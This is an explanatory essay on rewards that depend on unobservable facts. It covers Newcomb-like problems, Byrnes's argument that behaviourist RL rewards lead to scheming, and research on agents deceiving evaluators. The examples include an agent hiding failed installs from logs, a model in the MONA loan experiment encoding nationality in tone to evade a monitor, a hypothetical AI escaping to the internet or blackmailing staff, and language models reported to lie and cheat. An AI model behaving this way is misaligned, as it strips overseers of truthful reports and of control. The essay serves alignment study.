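# Rewards That Depend on Unobservable Facts, and Agents That Reason About Their Own Reward

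## What can a reward depend on, and what is a Newcomb-like problem?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring what it does. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari video games, and AI companies use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A designer writes or trains a rule, called the reward function, that assigns the scores, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to raise them. The reward function can only use the information it receives, which often doesn't include what the designer cares about, such as whether an office is clean, an answer is honest, or a patient recovers.

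### Agents, observations and rewards

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setting as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses it to update its internal state, a running record of its situation. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on that internal state. The environment also has a state, and the simplest models assume that each observation reveals that state completely.

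Real environments rarely let an agent observe their full state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must judge from error-prone sensors whether it is in a corridor, an open room or at a T-junction, so its true location is a hidden state. The robot needs a memory because, if it is looking for a printer and always makes the same move after the same sensor reading, it will take an infinite number of steps, on average, to reach it. The usual formal model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

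In the textbook version, the goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\,s_0\right]$$

Here *s* is the state at each step, *a* is the action, and *R* is the reward function. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes, given that the agent starts in state *s*₀ and follows π.

Murphy presents this formula under the heading of maximum expected utility, and the difference between reward and utility matters little as long as *R* receives the true state. In practice, they are different kinds of things. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to an outcome. If a donor's utility rises with each child who survives malaria, it rises whether or not she ever hears of the child. A reward is an event in which a person or a machine computes a number and passes it to the learning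 algorithm.

Most RL research also assumes that the agent observes its reward. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out this usually unstated assumption. In the standard POMDP, the agent chooses actions using only its past observations and actions. Learning algorithms sometimes let it use past rewards too, which treats the reward as an observation.

Receiving reward is also different from wanting it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, illustrates this with addictive drugs. On his account, the human brain runs a form of RL, and its built-in reward function would score the drug highly. But people plan using a learned estimate of how good things are, and that estimate can be low for the drug before they have tried it, so many people never do. A reward-seeker is an agent whose own aim is to receive reward, but an agent can be shaped by reward and aim at something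 else.

### Unobservable to whom?

The word "unobservable" covers at least three situations in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sometimes the agent cannot see the fact its reward depends on. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. If her money saves someone in Africa, she will usually not see it happen, though a survey team there could. Kosoy calls a reward imperceptible when the agent does not perceive it directly but some experiment, perhaps a costly one, would give an estimate of it. Kosoy distinguishes this from a reward that no experiment could give evidence about, such as the value Alice might place on a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no difference to anything.

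Sometimes the evaluator cannot see the fact. The evaluator is the person, program or trained model that computes the reward. Suppose a householder pays a plumber to replace a pipe inside a wall, and inspects the job after the plaster is back on. The plumber knows whether the new pipe is there and the householder does not, which is the reverse of Alice's situation.

And sometimes the fact lies inside the agent. A parent tells a child to apologise, and the child says sorry. Whether the child *is* sorry is a fact about the child's mind, and the words do not settle it. With the plumber, the householder could in principle knock a hole in the wall; there is no wall to knock through here. (An artificial neural network is a somewhat better case, since engineers can record every number inside it. Working out what the numbers mean is another matter.)

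Byrnes thinks that human brains produce rewards for purely internal events. His example is a person who hears a confusing remark from somebody important and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The person feels pleasure at that moment, though nothing in the outside world has changed. He makes the same claim about sympathy, which people can feel for a faraway friend just because they believe the friend is suffering.

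A fact can be unobservable in several of these ways at once. For example, an evaluator who reads only a language model's text cannot observe whether the model believes what it writes, because that fact is inside the agent. If the model has no reliable access to its own beliefs, in a sense the agent cannot observe it either.

### Behaviourist rewards

Byrnes also classifies reward functions in a way that is independent of the distinctions above. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he defines a behaviourist reward as one that "depends only on externally-visible actions, behaviors, and/or the state of the world". The name comes from behaviourism, the twentieth-century school of psychology that, in what he admits is a slight caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings and studied only what an animal visibly does. He coined the term to argue that such rewards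 lead AI systems to scheme, which means to appear cooperative while looking for chances to act against their overseers' wishes undetected.

Both common ways of writing a reward function fit the definition. In one, the reward encodes an outcome, such as a high score in a video game or a win in a race. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made language models into usable assistants. In RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, on many examples of good and bad behaviour. The reward model takes the text that the language model produces and outputs a number. That number depends only on the text, not on how the language model arrived at it.

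A non-behaviourist reward depends on what happens inside the agent, such as its beliefs or plans. Byrnes says these are rare in textbooks, but the curiosity reward, which an agent gets for meeting something new to it, is well established. In a common version, the reward measures how badly the agent predicted what it would see, so an unchanged room gives a large reward on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth, because the agent's expectations have changed. An interpretability-based reward would use a tool to read the agent's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network) and would go up or down according to what the tool found.

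Whether a reward is behaviourist depends on whether the facts it is computed from are inside or outside the agent, not on whether anyone can observe them. A reward equal to the number of paperclips in a distant galaxy is behaviourist, even though neither the agent nor anyone on Earth can count them, because that number is part of the state of the world and has nothing to do with what the agent thinks. A reward computed from the agent's internal activations is non-behaviourist, even if an engineer can read those activations with an interpretability tool.

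Byrnes's wording leaves some room for doubt. *Self-dialogue* (2025), his earlier and longer treatment of the same subject, describes a behaviourist reward as depending purely on "externally-observable things". The paperclips in the galaxy fit that description in principle, because a traveller who got there could count them without opening up the agent, though the phrase could be read as excluding them. The phrase "the state of the world" is a more serious problem, because the agent's hardware is part of the world. Byrnes's contrast with interpretability-based rewards makes it clear that he means the world outside the agent's mind. Taken literally, the phrase would include the agent's own activations, and every reward would be behaviourist.

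### From the world to a reading of the world

The paperclip reward is well defined, but no one could compute it. To train anything, an engineer would have to replace it with something else, perhaps a telescope image or a model's guess at the count. Rewards that depend on nearer things also need a substitute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that every reward, even the points in a board game, has to be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a circuit.

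Let *w* be the state of the world, *U(w)* the value the designer places on it, and *m(w)* the instruments' reading. The designer would like the reward to be *U(w)*, but the implemented reward is some function of *m(w)*. Two states that produce the same reading therefore get the same reward, even if the designer values them very differently.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot whose task is to achieve a clean office, but whose reward depends on how many messes it sees. The robot can bring that number to zero by closing its eyes. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Alex Turner argues that one observation can correspond to many states of the world, so nobody can tell from a reward on observations alone whether it will lead to good behaviour. The behaviour also depends on the agent's surroundings. A reward for seeing blue may lead an agent to gather blue blocks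 in a room that contains only blocks, and to paint in a room that also contains blue paint.

A reward that depends only on readings can still be correct. Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, any true objective has an equivalent reward function defined only on actions and observations. The construction replaces the hidden state with a belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The cleaning robot would then gain nothing by closing its eyes, because an office does not become likelier to be clean when the robot stops looking at it. However, such a reward usually depends on the past in long and complicated ways, and they judge it prohibitively hard to use in practice.

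Non-behaviourist rewards have the same limitation. A tool that inspects an agent's activations for signs of a dishonest plan might give the same reading for two quite different plans.

Wireheading means obtaining high reward by controlling the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, an agent that plays a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person. An agent can wirehead by controlling only the inputs, as in the delusion box, a thought experiment in which a device lets an agent choose its own observations.

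### Newcomb's problem

An agent's choice can also be evidence about a fact that the agent cannot see and does not affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after William Newcomb and set out by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The problem has the same structure at 90 per cent, so it does not need a near-perfect predictor.

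An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it. The contents of the boxes are now fixed.

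| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on performing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, boil this down to picking the action with the best "news value". One-boxing would be good news about the opaque box, and two-boxing would be bad news:

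$$\text{one box: } 0.9\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.1\times 0=900{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.1\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000=101{,}000$$

So EDT takes one box by a wide margin, and it would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. If *p* is the predictor's accuracy, EDT gives one-boxing the higher expected payoff whenever 1,000,000*p* > 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, which means whenever *p* > 0.5005.

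Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value. The choice doesn't affect what is already in the opaque box. If *q* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever *q* is, and would still be if the agent could see inside the box, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

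The formulas for the two theories are almost identical. In MacDermott and colleagues' notation, EDT maximises 𝔼[*U* | *D* = *d*], the expected utility given that the decision *D* turns out to be *d*, while CDT maximises 𝔼[*U* | do(*D* = *d*)]. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means that the decision is set to *d* from outside. A decision set from outside carries no information about what sort of agent was making it, and therefore none about what the predictor foresaw.

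Philosophers have not settled which answer is right. One-boxers argue that they earn more, averaging $900,000 over many rounds to the two-boxers' $101,000. A standard reply is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Soares, in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, accepts that some games are rigged in this way. In one of his examples, every player submits a program that presses a green or a blue button, and the host pays $10 to everyone whose program presses the opposite button to yours, so you cannot win whatever you submit. He argues that Newcomb's problem is different because anyone can get the million by taking one box. That seems a fair answer to the complaint of rigging, but it doesn't change the causal calculation, because taking both boxes still gains you an extra $1,000 once the predictor has gone.

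EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss alongside Newcomb's. In this hypothetical, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The CDT agent smokes. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, but abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. Agents that follow some refined versions of EDT do smoke, but the same refinements lead them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

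Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. A good predictor evaluates the same function when it models the agent. An FDT agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning.

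FDT also disagrees with EDT when both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing the money. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there. An FDT agent takes only the second box, because it evaluates its whole rule for responding to what it sees.

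MacDermott and colleagues call a problem Newcomb-like when an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. The lesion problem qualifies even though it involves no predictor. Soares uses a narrower definition, which requires that another agent know something, even imperfectly, about how you decide. People rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or a reliable predictor of their choices. MacDermott and colleagues observe that AI systems may meet both quite often, because others can duplicate or inspect their code and weights. An evaluator is well placed to do this, and if it sets a reward according to what it expects the agent to do, it is itself the predictor.

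## Does rewarding only visible behaviour teach an agent to avoid being caught?

Most evaluators score an agent on what they have seen it do, without trying to predict its behaviour. If a company trains an assistant with a penalty for lying, the assistant loses reward when somebody notices a lie, so a penalty for *being caught* lying would take away the same reward on the same occasions. Byrnes bases his case against behaviourist rewards on this point.

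### From missed lies to scheming

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes starts from the claim that an agent can only learn to follow a rule by sometimes breaking it and losing reward. No evaluator will catch every breach, especially borderline ones, such as leaving out an awkward detail. So training punishes some breaches and rewards others. "Follow the rules" is then an unreliable predictor of reward, while "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" predicts it every time. Byrnes concludes that the agent will come to like breaches that go unnoticed and dislike those that are punished.

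Byrnes then argues that this attitude will spread from small breaches to enormous ones. His usual example is an AI in a laboratory that would like to smuggle a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power by any means available. The copy would be useful for almost any goal. If the AI's goal is to win video games, the copy can buy computing power for practice. If its goal is to write a great scientific paper, the copy can run experiments and hire ghostwriters, and if its goal is just to get reward, the copy can blackmail the staff. Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because RL algorithms don't generally find the best possible strategy in an environment as complex as the real world.

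The conclusion is about what the AI wants, and he leaves open whether it will ever get the chance to act on it. An AI with those wants still counts as scheming under his definition, even if it never finds an opening and always behaves impeccably. The argument also doesn't require the AI to think about reward at all; it could sincerely want to write a good paper.

Byrnes's argument is mostly about what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI as capable as a person that would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does, using a form of RL that nobody has invented yet. He extends the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL and not from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. When he wrote the post in July 2025, he thought no existing language model met this condition.

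### When does a breach pay?

Suppose an agent earns 1 for doing a task honestly. If it cheats, it earns 1.5 when the evaluator misses the cheating and −10 when the evaluator catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating has the higher expected reward when

$$1.5(1-p)-10p>1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{0.5}{11.5}\approx 0.043$$

So if an evaluator catches fewer than about 4.3 per cent of breaches, the agent's expected reward is higher for cheating than for honesty. If the penalty rises to 100, the threshold falls to 0.5/101.5, or about 0.5 per cent. For an honest reward *h*, an undetected reward *b* and a penalty *c*, the threshold is (*b* − *h*)/(*b* + *c*). A larger penalty lowers the threshold, but it only reaches zero if undetected cheating earns no more than honesty.

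Large penalties can also cancel the reward for honest work if the evaluator sometimes makes false accusations. With a penalty of 100 and one false accusation per hundred tasks, an honest agent's average reward falls from 1 to slightly below 0.

Even a high average detection rate may not prevent cheating if the agent can tell where the evaluator is looking. Suppose half the tasks run on a monitored server, where the evaluator catches 40 per cent of cheating, and half run on a server that nobody watches. The overall detection rate is 20 per cent, far above the threshold. An agent that cheats everywhere averages −0.8 and an honest one averages 1. But the agent earns the most, an average of 1.25, by cheating only on the unwatched server, where it can't be caught.

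This arithmetic compares the rewards for different kinds of behaviour, but we can't use it to predict what an agent will learn. An agent that never tried cheating on the unwatched server would not learn that cheating there increases its reward. One that did try might pick up a narrow habit ("cheat on this server") or a broad one ("cheat when nobody will notice"). Both habits earn 1.25 in training and lead to different behaviour only in situations that training did not include. Byrnes's argument depends on agents learning the broad habit, and I think most of the disagreement about his argument is over whether they will.

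### Planted tests

Developers can stage a fake opportunity to break the rules (a honeypot), such as an apparently unguarded route to the internet, and penalise an agent that takes it. An agent that can't distinguish honeypots from real opportunities has reason to avoid both. Byrnes doesn't object to using honeypots this way, though he expects very powerful AIs to recognise them. But he denies that the penalties will make an agent stop *wanting* to escape.

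In December 2025 he added an example to the post. A man in prison tries to escape a few times, and each time the guards catch him and punish him harshly. After a later riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus outside is about to leave for a country that won't extradite him. Anyone would expect him to leave rather than wait in the empty prison for the police.

The prisoner is an imperfect comparison because he wanted his freedom long before anyone punished him for seeking it, whereas an agent in training receives penalties while its wants are still forming. Byrnes's other analogy avoids this problem. He likes good scones, and when he buys a lousy one, he learns that this scone was lousy but still likes good ones. Similarly, an agent that falls for a honeypot would learn that this kind of breach gets caught, and would get better at distinguishing it from breaches that don't.

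That explanation assumes the agent already knows that some breaches are rewarded. An agent that had been penalised for every breach it tried would presumably stop committing them. Evaluators surely miss some minor breaches early in training, so the assumption is reasonable for small omissions and flattery. It is less clear that an agent would group escaping onto the internet with leaving out a detail, when every escape it has tried has been penalised.

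### More labels, from people who cannot see everything

Byrnes argues that even many labelled examples would not teach a reward model to recognise sneaky behaviour in general, because an agent able to fool a person can also fool a classifier trained on that person's labels. Classifiers are known to give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and RL is good at finding those inputs. Developers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but the penalty would also discourage new ideas.

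A commenter on the post objected that statisticians have had a better remedy for decades. The reward function can estimate its uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from each reward estimate, for example five standard deviations. The agent then gains by finding a safe way to investigate an unfamiliar plan, because better information shrinks the deduction. This would help where the reward estimates are uncertain. But if the labellers are confidently wrong about something, more labels will shrink the deduction without correcting the mistake.

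Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does in that situation. In their model, a person compares two records of an agent's work and picks the better one. The agent sees the full state of its environment, while the person sees only part of it, such as a log file. Let *s* be everything that happened, *G(s)* its true value to the person, and *O(s)* what the person sees. The person forms a belief *B* about what might have happened, and judges the record by its expected value under that belief:

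$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

The person usually picks the record that looks better, but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of preferring *s* to *s′* is

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s')\right]\right)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliable the person is. The standard RLHF algorithm assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns *G*<sub>obs</sub>, up to a constant, and trains the agent to do work that looks good.

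Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the person overestimate its work more than a truly optimal agent would, and so gets a higher apparent score. In overjustification, the agent makes the person underestimate its work less than a truly optimal agent would, but does worse work. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student with a weekly one-hour meeting who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

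They prove that if the policy that looks best and the policy that is best come apart, the one that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Let *J*(π) be the true average value of a policy π, *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) its apparent value, and *E*⁺(π) and *E*⁻(π) the average amounts by which the person overestimates and underestimates it. By definition,

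$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

A policy with a lower true value can only have a higher apparent value if *E*⁺ is larger or *E*⁻ is smaller.

In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. A normal attempt logs success or failure, but the agent can redirect the error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. The drivers are worth 1 alone and 11 with CUDA. A logged failure brings the total to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −4 − *r*, where *r* is how much the person dislikes the concealment. When the log shows only the drivers, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If they think the probability of a hidden failure is *p*<sub>H</sub>, they value this log at 1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>(5 + *r*). They therefore rate a hidden failure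 above a logged one whenever *p*<sub>H</sub> < 5/(5 + *r*).

For example, suppose *r* is 5, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the person has a 20 per cent chance of suspecting concealment.

| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, logged | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, hidden | −9 | −1 |
| Policy of logging everything, on average | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Policy of hiding errors, on average | 1 | 5 |

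RLHF would choose the policy that hides errors. With *r* at 5, the person's suspicion of concealment would have to be above 50 per cent to prevent this. If *r* were 95, a suspicion above 5 per cent would be enough. As with the cheating agent, a heavier penalty lowers the threshold without removing it, but here the threshold applies to the person's suspicion, not the actual rate of detection.

A more suspicious evaluator can also make the agent behave worse. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a sufficiently suspicious person rates a log that stops there below one that openly shows a failed installation. RLHF then selects an agent that overjustifies, attempting the CUDA installation anyway just to have something to show the evaluator.

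Lang and colleagues also trained policies on choices from a simulated person, and the policies switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. This supports the first half of Byrnes's argument, that scoring an agent on what a person sees can reward concealment. The simulated person is also a better judge than a real one, who would have less consistent preferences and wouldn't compute expected values over everything that might have happened. But the agent has only a handful of commands to choose from, so the example can't show whether an agent that learns to hide error messages would go on to want anything worse.

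### Could the learning algorithm allow for the evaluator's mistakes?

If developers knew what the evaluator wrongly believed, they could in principle correct for it. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave it positive feedback because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting that feedback as approval of the grasp the evaluator thought they saw, rather than of what the hand did.

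Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this in four small cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. A learner that knew the simulated person's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has arranged to hide errors, so the person's choices reveal only an average value for the two. A learner could give an arbitrarily high reward to success with error-hiding on and still match every choice the person made.

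Lang and Forré make the approach more realistic by assuming that people judge a few features of the agent's behaviour rather than its entire history. They prove that feedback is enough to determine a person's values if the person's beliefs, taken together across everything they might observe, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. This condition fails if, for example, an evaluator assumes that every tidy report is also accurate, and then no amount of feedback will reveal how much the evaluator values accuracy apart from tidiness. The paper is theoretical, and its proposal to use large AI models to model evaluators' beliefs is still preliminary.

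Evaluators' beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to what they have just seen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) primed people with different ideas about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever evaluators are significantly uncertain, including about the future, and proposes showing them a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback.

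*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with the opposite case, in which the AI system can't see the user's goals, beliefs or mood. Its reward model uses an estimate of this hidden state based on the whole interaction, because the latest message alone may be ambiguous. That should help a system understand its user, but it doesn't address an agent that knows something its evaluator doesn't.

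### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the reward for elaborate deception without requiring the evaluator to detect it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that pays off later. MONA reinforces an action only for its immediate reward *r*<sup>I</sup> and an approval score *r*<sup>A</sup>:

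$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\left[r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

The approval score is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action will help later. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the evaluator can see in advance why each step is useful.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary RL in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

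Another setting tested whether a model would evade a monitor. The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it, because the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant, it called the ratio of debt to income very low. For an English applicant with identical finances, it warned of very little disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality. In the last setting, a simple grid with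 boxes and a camera, MONA also prevented an agent from blocking the camera to score twice.

The loan experiment does not fully demonstrate Byrnes's argument. It shows that RL will reinforce a forbidden use of information that the monitor misses, but not that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide that use. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before RL began.

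MONA also depends on the approval score being a forecast. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model took over and made the loan decision, the trained model again learned to encode nationality. For the same reason, they are wary of the *RLHS* proposal to show evaluators the simulated outcome, which may help prevent deception in a single answer but can reward tricks that take several steps.

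MONA does not protect against misbehaviour within one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. An agent trained with it still has an incentive to make the evaluator think well of its current action. Within each step, a lie is still penalised only if it is caught, though it can no longer earn reward by setting up a later lie.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make AI less capable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may. They say MONA would be unlikely to find anything like Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend using MONA on current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

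Byrnes also worries that an agent trained on short tasks could acquire long-term desires by accident. Rohin Shah, *MONA*'s senior author, replied in a comment on the post that if this were the main argument, the conclusion should be that scheming might happen, not that we are doomed. Byrnes agreed and edited the post to make it clearer that this worry is secondary.

Shah thinks that even ordinary RL has some built-in protection. Each reward depends on what the agent did over a limited period, so a plan to seize power should only become attractive if it leads to reward within that period, which is currently short. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable tasks need a long memory. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. That is a good reason to doubt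 that short training limits the plans of a brain-like AGI, but it applies less to language models trained with 2025 methods, about which Byrnes deliberately made weaker claims.

### Will agents prefer the simpler rule?

"Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules except when nobody will notice", and learning algorithms often favour simple solutions. Byrnes replies that RL already copes with exceptions. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. In his view, a preference for simplicity could break a tie if the agent had no relevant evidence, but this agent has seen for itself that sneaky breaches pay. (His original reply also implied that an AI unable to develop complicated preferences could not be dangerous. He corrected this after Jeremy Gillen pointed it out.)

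The Pac-Man example shows that an agent can learn the exception, but blue ghosts are easy to see and appear in every game. Undetected breaches may be rare, and the agent may have no obvious sign beforehand that the evaluator will miss one. Simplicity could then matter a good deal, particularly if training ends before the exceptions have earned much reward.

### Evaluators that improve alongside the agent

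In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about RL when the reward function gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean something like using AI assistants to catch sneaky behaviour. He originally objected that the assistants would not be perfect and that they would be scheming too, since developers would have to train them somehow.

Shah disputed both in the comments. He wrote that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI had perfect abilities but any helpful AI must be flawed. He suggested that developers could train the assistants by starting with a human who isn't scheming and using each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next one, though he didn't claim that this would clearly work.

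Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to what he had written and revised the section. He also put less emphasis on another part of his argument, in which an agent slides from flattery to manipulation to mind control, with no clear line at which anyone could stop it. He now grants that AI assistants might keep the agent from sliding very far. But he still thinks that an agent that gets away with small things will want to get away with large ones. He compares it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and decides he wants to go to outer space. It's easy to keep the child out of a rocket, but to keep him from wanting to go, you would have to follow him around and stop him from ever climbing anything.

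On the arithmetic above, Shah is right that the assistants don't have to be perfect. If they catch more than 4.3 per cent of every kind of cheating that the agent can recognise, the agent earns more by being honest. Byrnes's argument depends on there being some kind that they nearly always miss, and small omissions and slightly slanted descriptions are good candidates. The example of the child who climbs things illustrates how these could lead to a wish to take over the world, but it is not evidence that they would.

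### The good behaviour of today's models

The obvious objection is that developers already train language models with behaviourist rewards, and these models don't seem to want to stage coups. Byrnes gives two reasons why RLHF has been fairly harmless. First, most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and developers keep RLHF from changing the model very much. Without that limit, he expects the model would exploit flaws in the reward by producing nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AGI pursuing the same flawed reward could think of a plan that works on the first try. Second, RLHF resembles MONA in that it usually rewards a response for how it looks and not for what it leads to months later.

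Byrnes is less reassuring about RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work, for example whether it has solved a mathematics problem or written code that passes its tests. As of 2025, models trained this way had often lied and cheated. Byrnes thought developers would know how to train away lies as obvious as those of o3, an OpenAI model of that period, so he did not count this behaviour as the failure he is worried about. He worries that developers will lengthen the tasks and increase the amount of RL until the good habits from pretraining wear off.

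This makes his position hard to test by watching what models do. He can attribute their good behaviour so far to the limited role of RL. If a future model trained with much more RL also behaved well, he would expect the same of a schemer that had not yet found its opportunity. Asking the model whether it would steal money and launch coups if it could get away with it would not help, because a schemer and an honest model would both say no.

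## Can a reward read an agent's internal states without teaching it to hide them?

A schemer and an honest model would both deny planning to steal money, but their internal states presumably differ. If a tool could detect that difference in the activations, developers could make the reward depend on it, so a lie would lower the agent's reward even if it fooled every human reader. But training might then change the activations so that they look honest to the tool, without making the agent any more honest.

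### Rewards that already depend on beliefs

The curiosity reward, often called a curiosity bonus, already depends on the agent's expectations. If a model *f* inside the agent predicts the next observation from the current observation *o* and action *a*, the bonus is the size of the error:

$$r_t=\left\lVert f(o_t,a_t)-o_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

The bonus has a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. An agent that comes across a television showing random static may stay in front of it forever, since it can never predict the next frame. But the agent usually can't keep its predictions bad on purpose, because a separate rule trains *f* to predict as well as it can, and the reward only affects where the agent goes.

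Byrnes's other examples are compassion and the wish for approval. He thinks that in both cases a belief alone can trigger a reward in the human brain. This is a hypothesis about neuroscience, and he says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his armchair hypothesising needs to be grounded in experimental data.

*Reward function design* uses spiders to explain why evolution might build a brain this way. Genes can specify a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider. They can't specify one that reacts to the belief that a spider is hidden nearby, because that belief depends on learned concepts, and the genes don't determine which neurons will hold them. But if only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, a frightened person could feel better by shutting their eyes, much like the cleaning robot. Byrnes thinks the brain also contains predictors, which he calls thought assessors,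 that learn to predict the hardwired circuit's reaction from the person's thoughts. The thought of a hidden spider has a lot in common with the thought of a visible one, so the predictor responds to both, and the thought alone produces a real negative reward.

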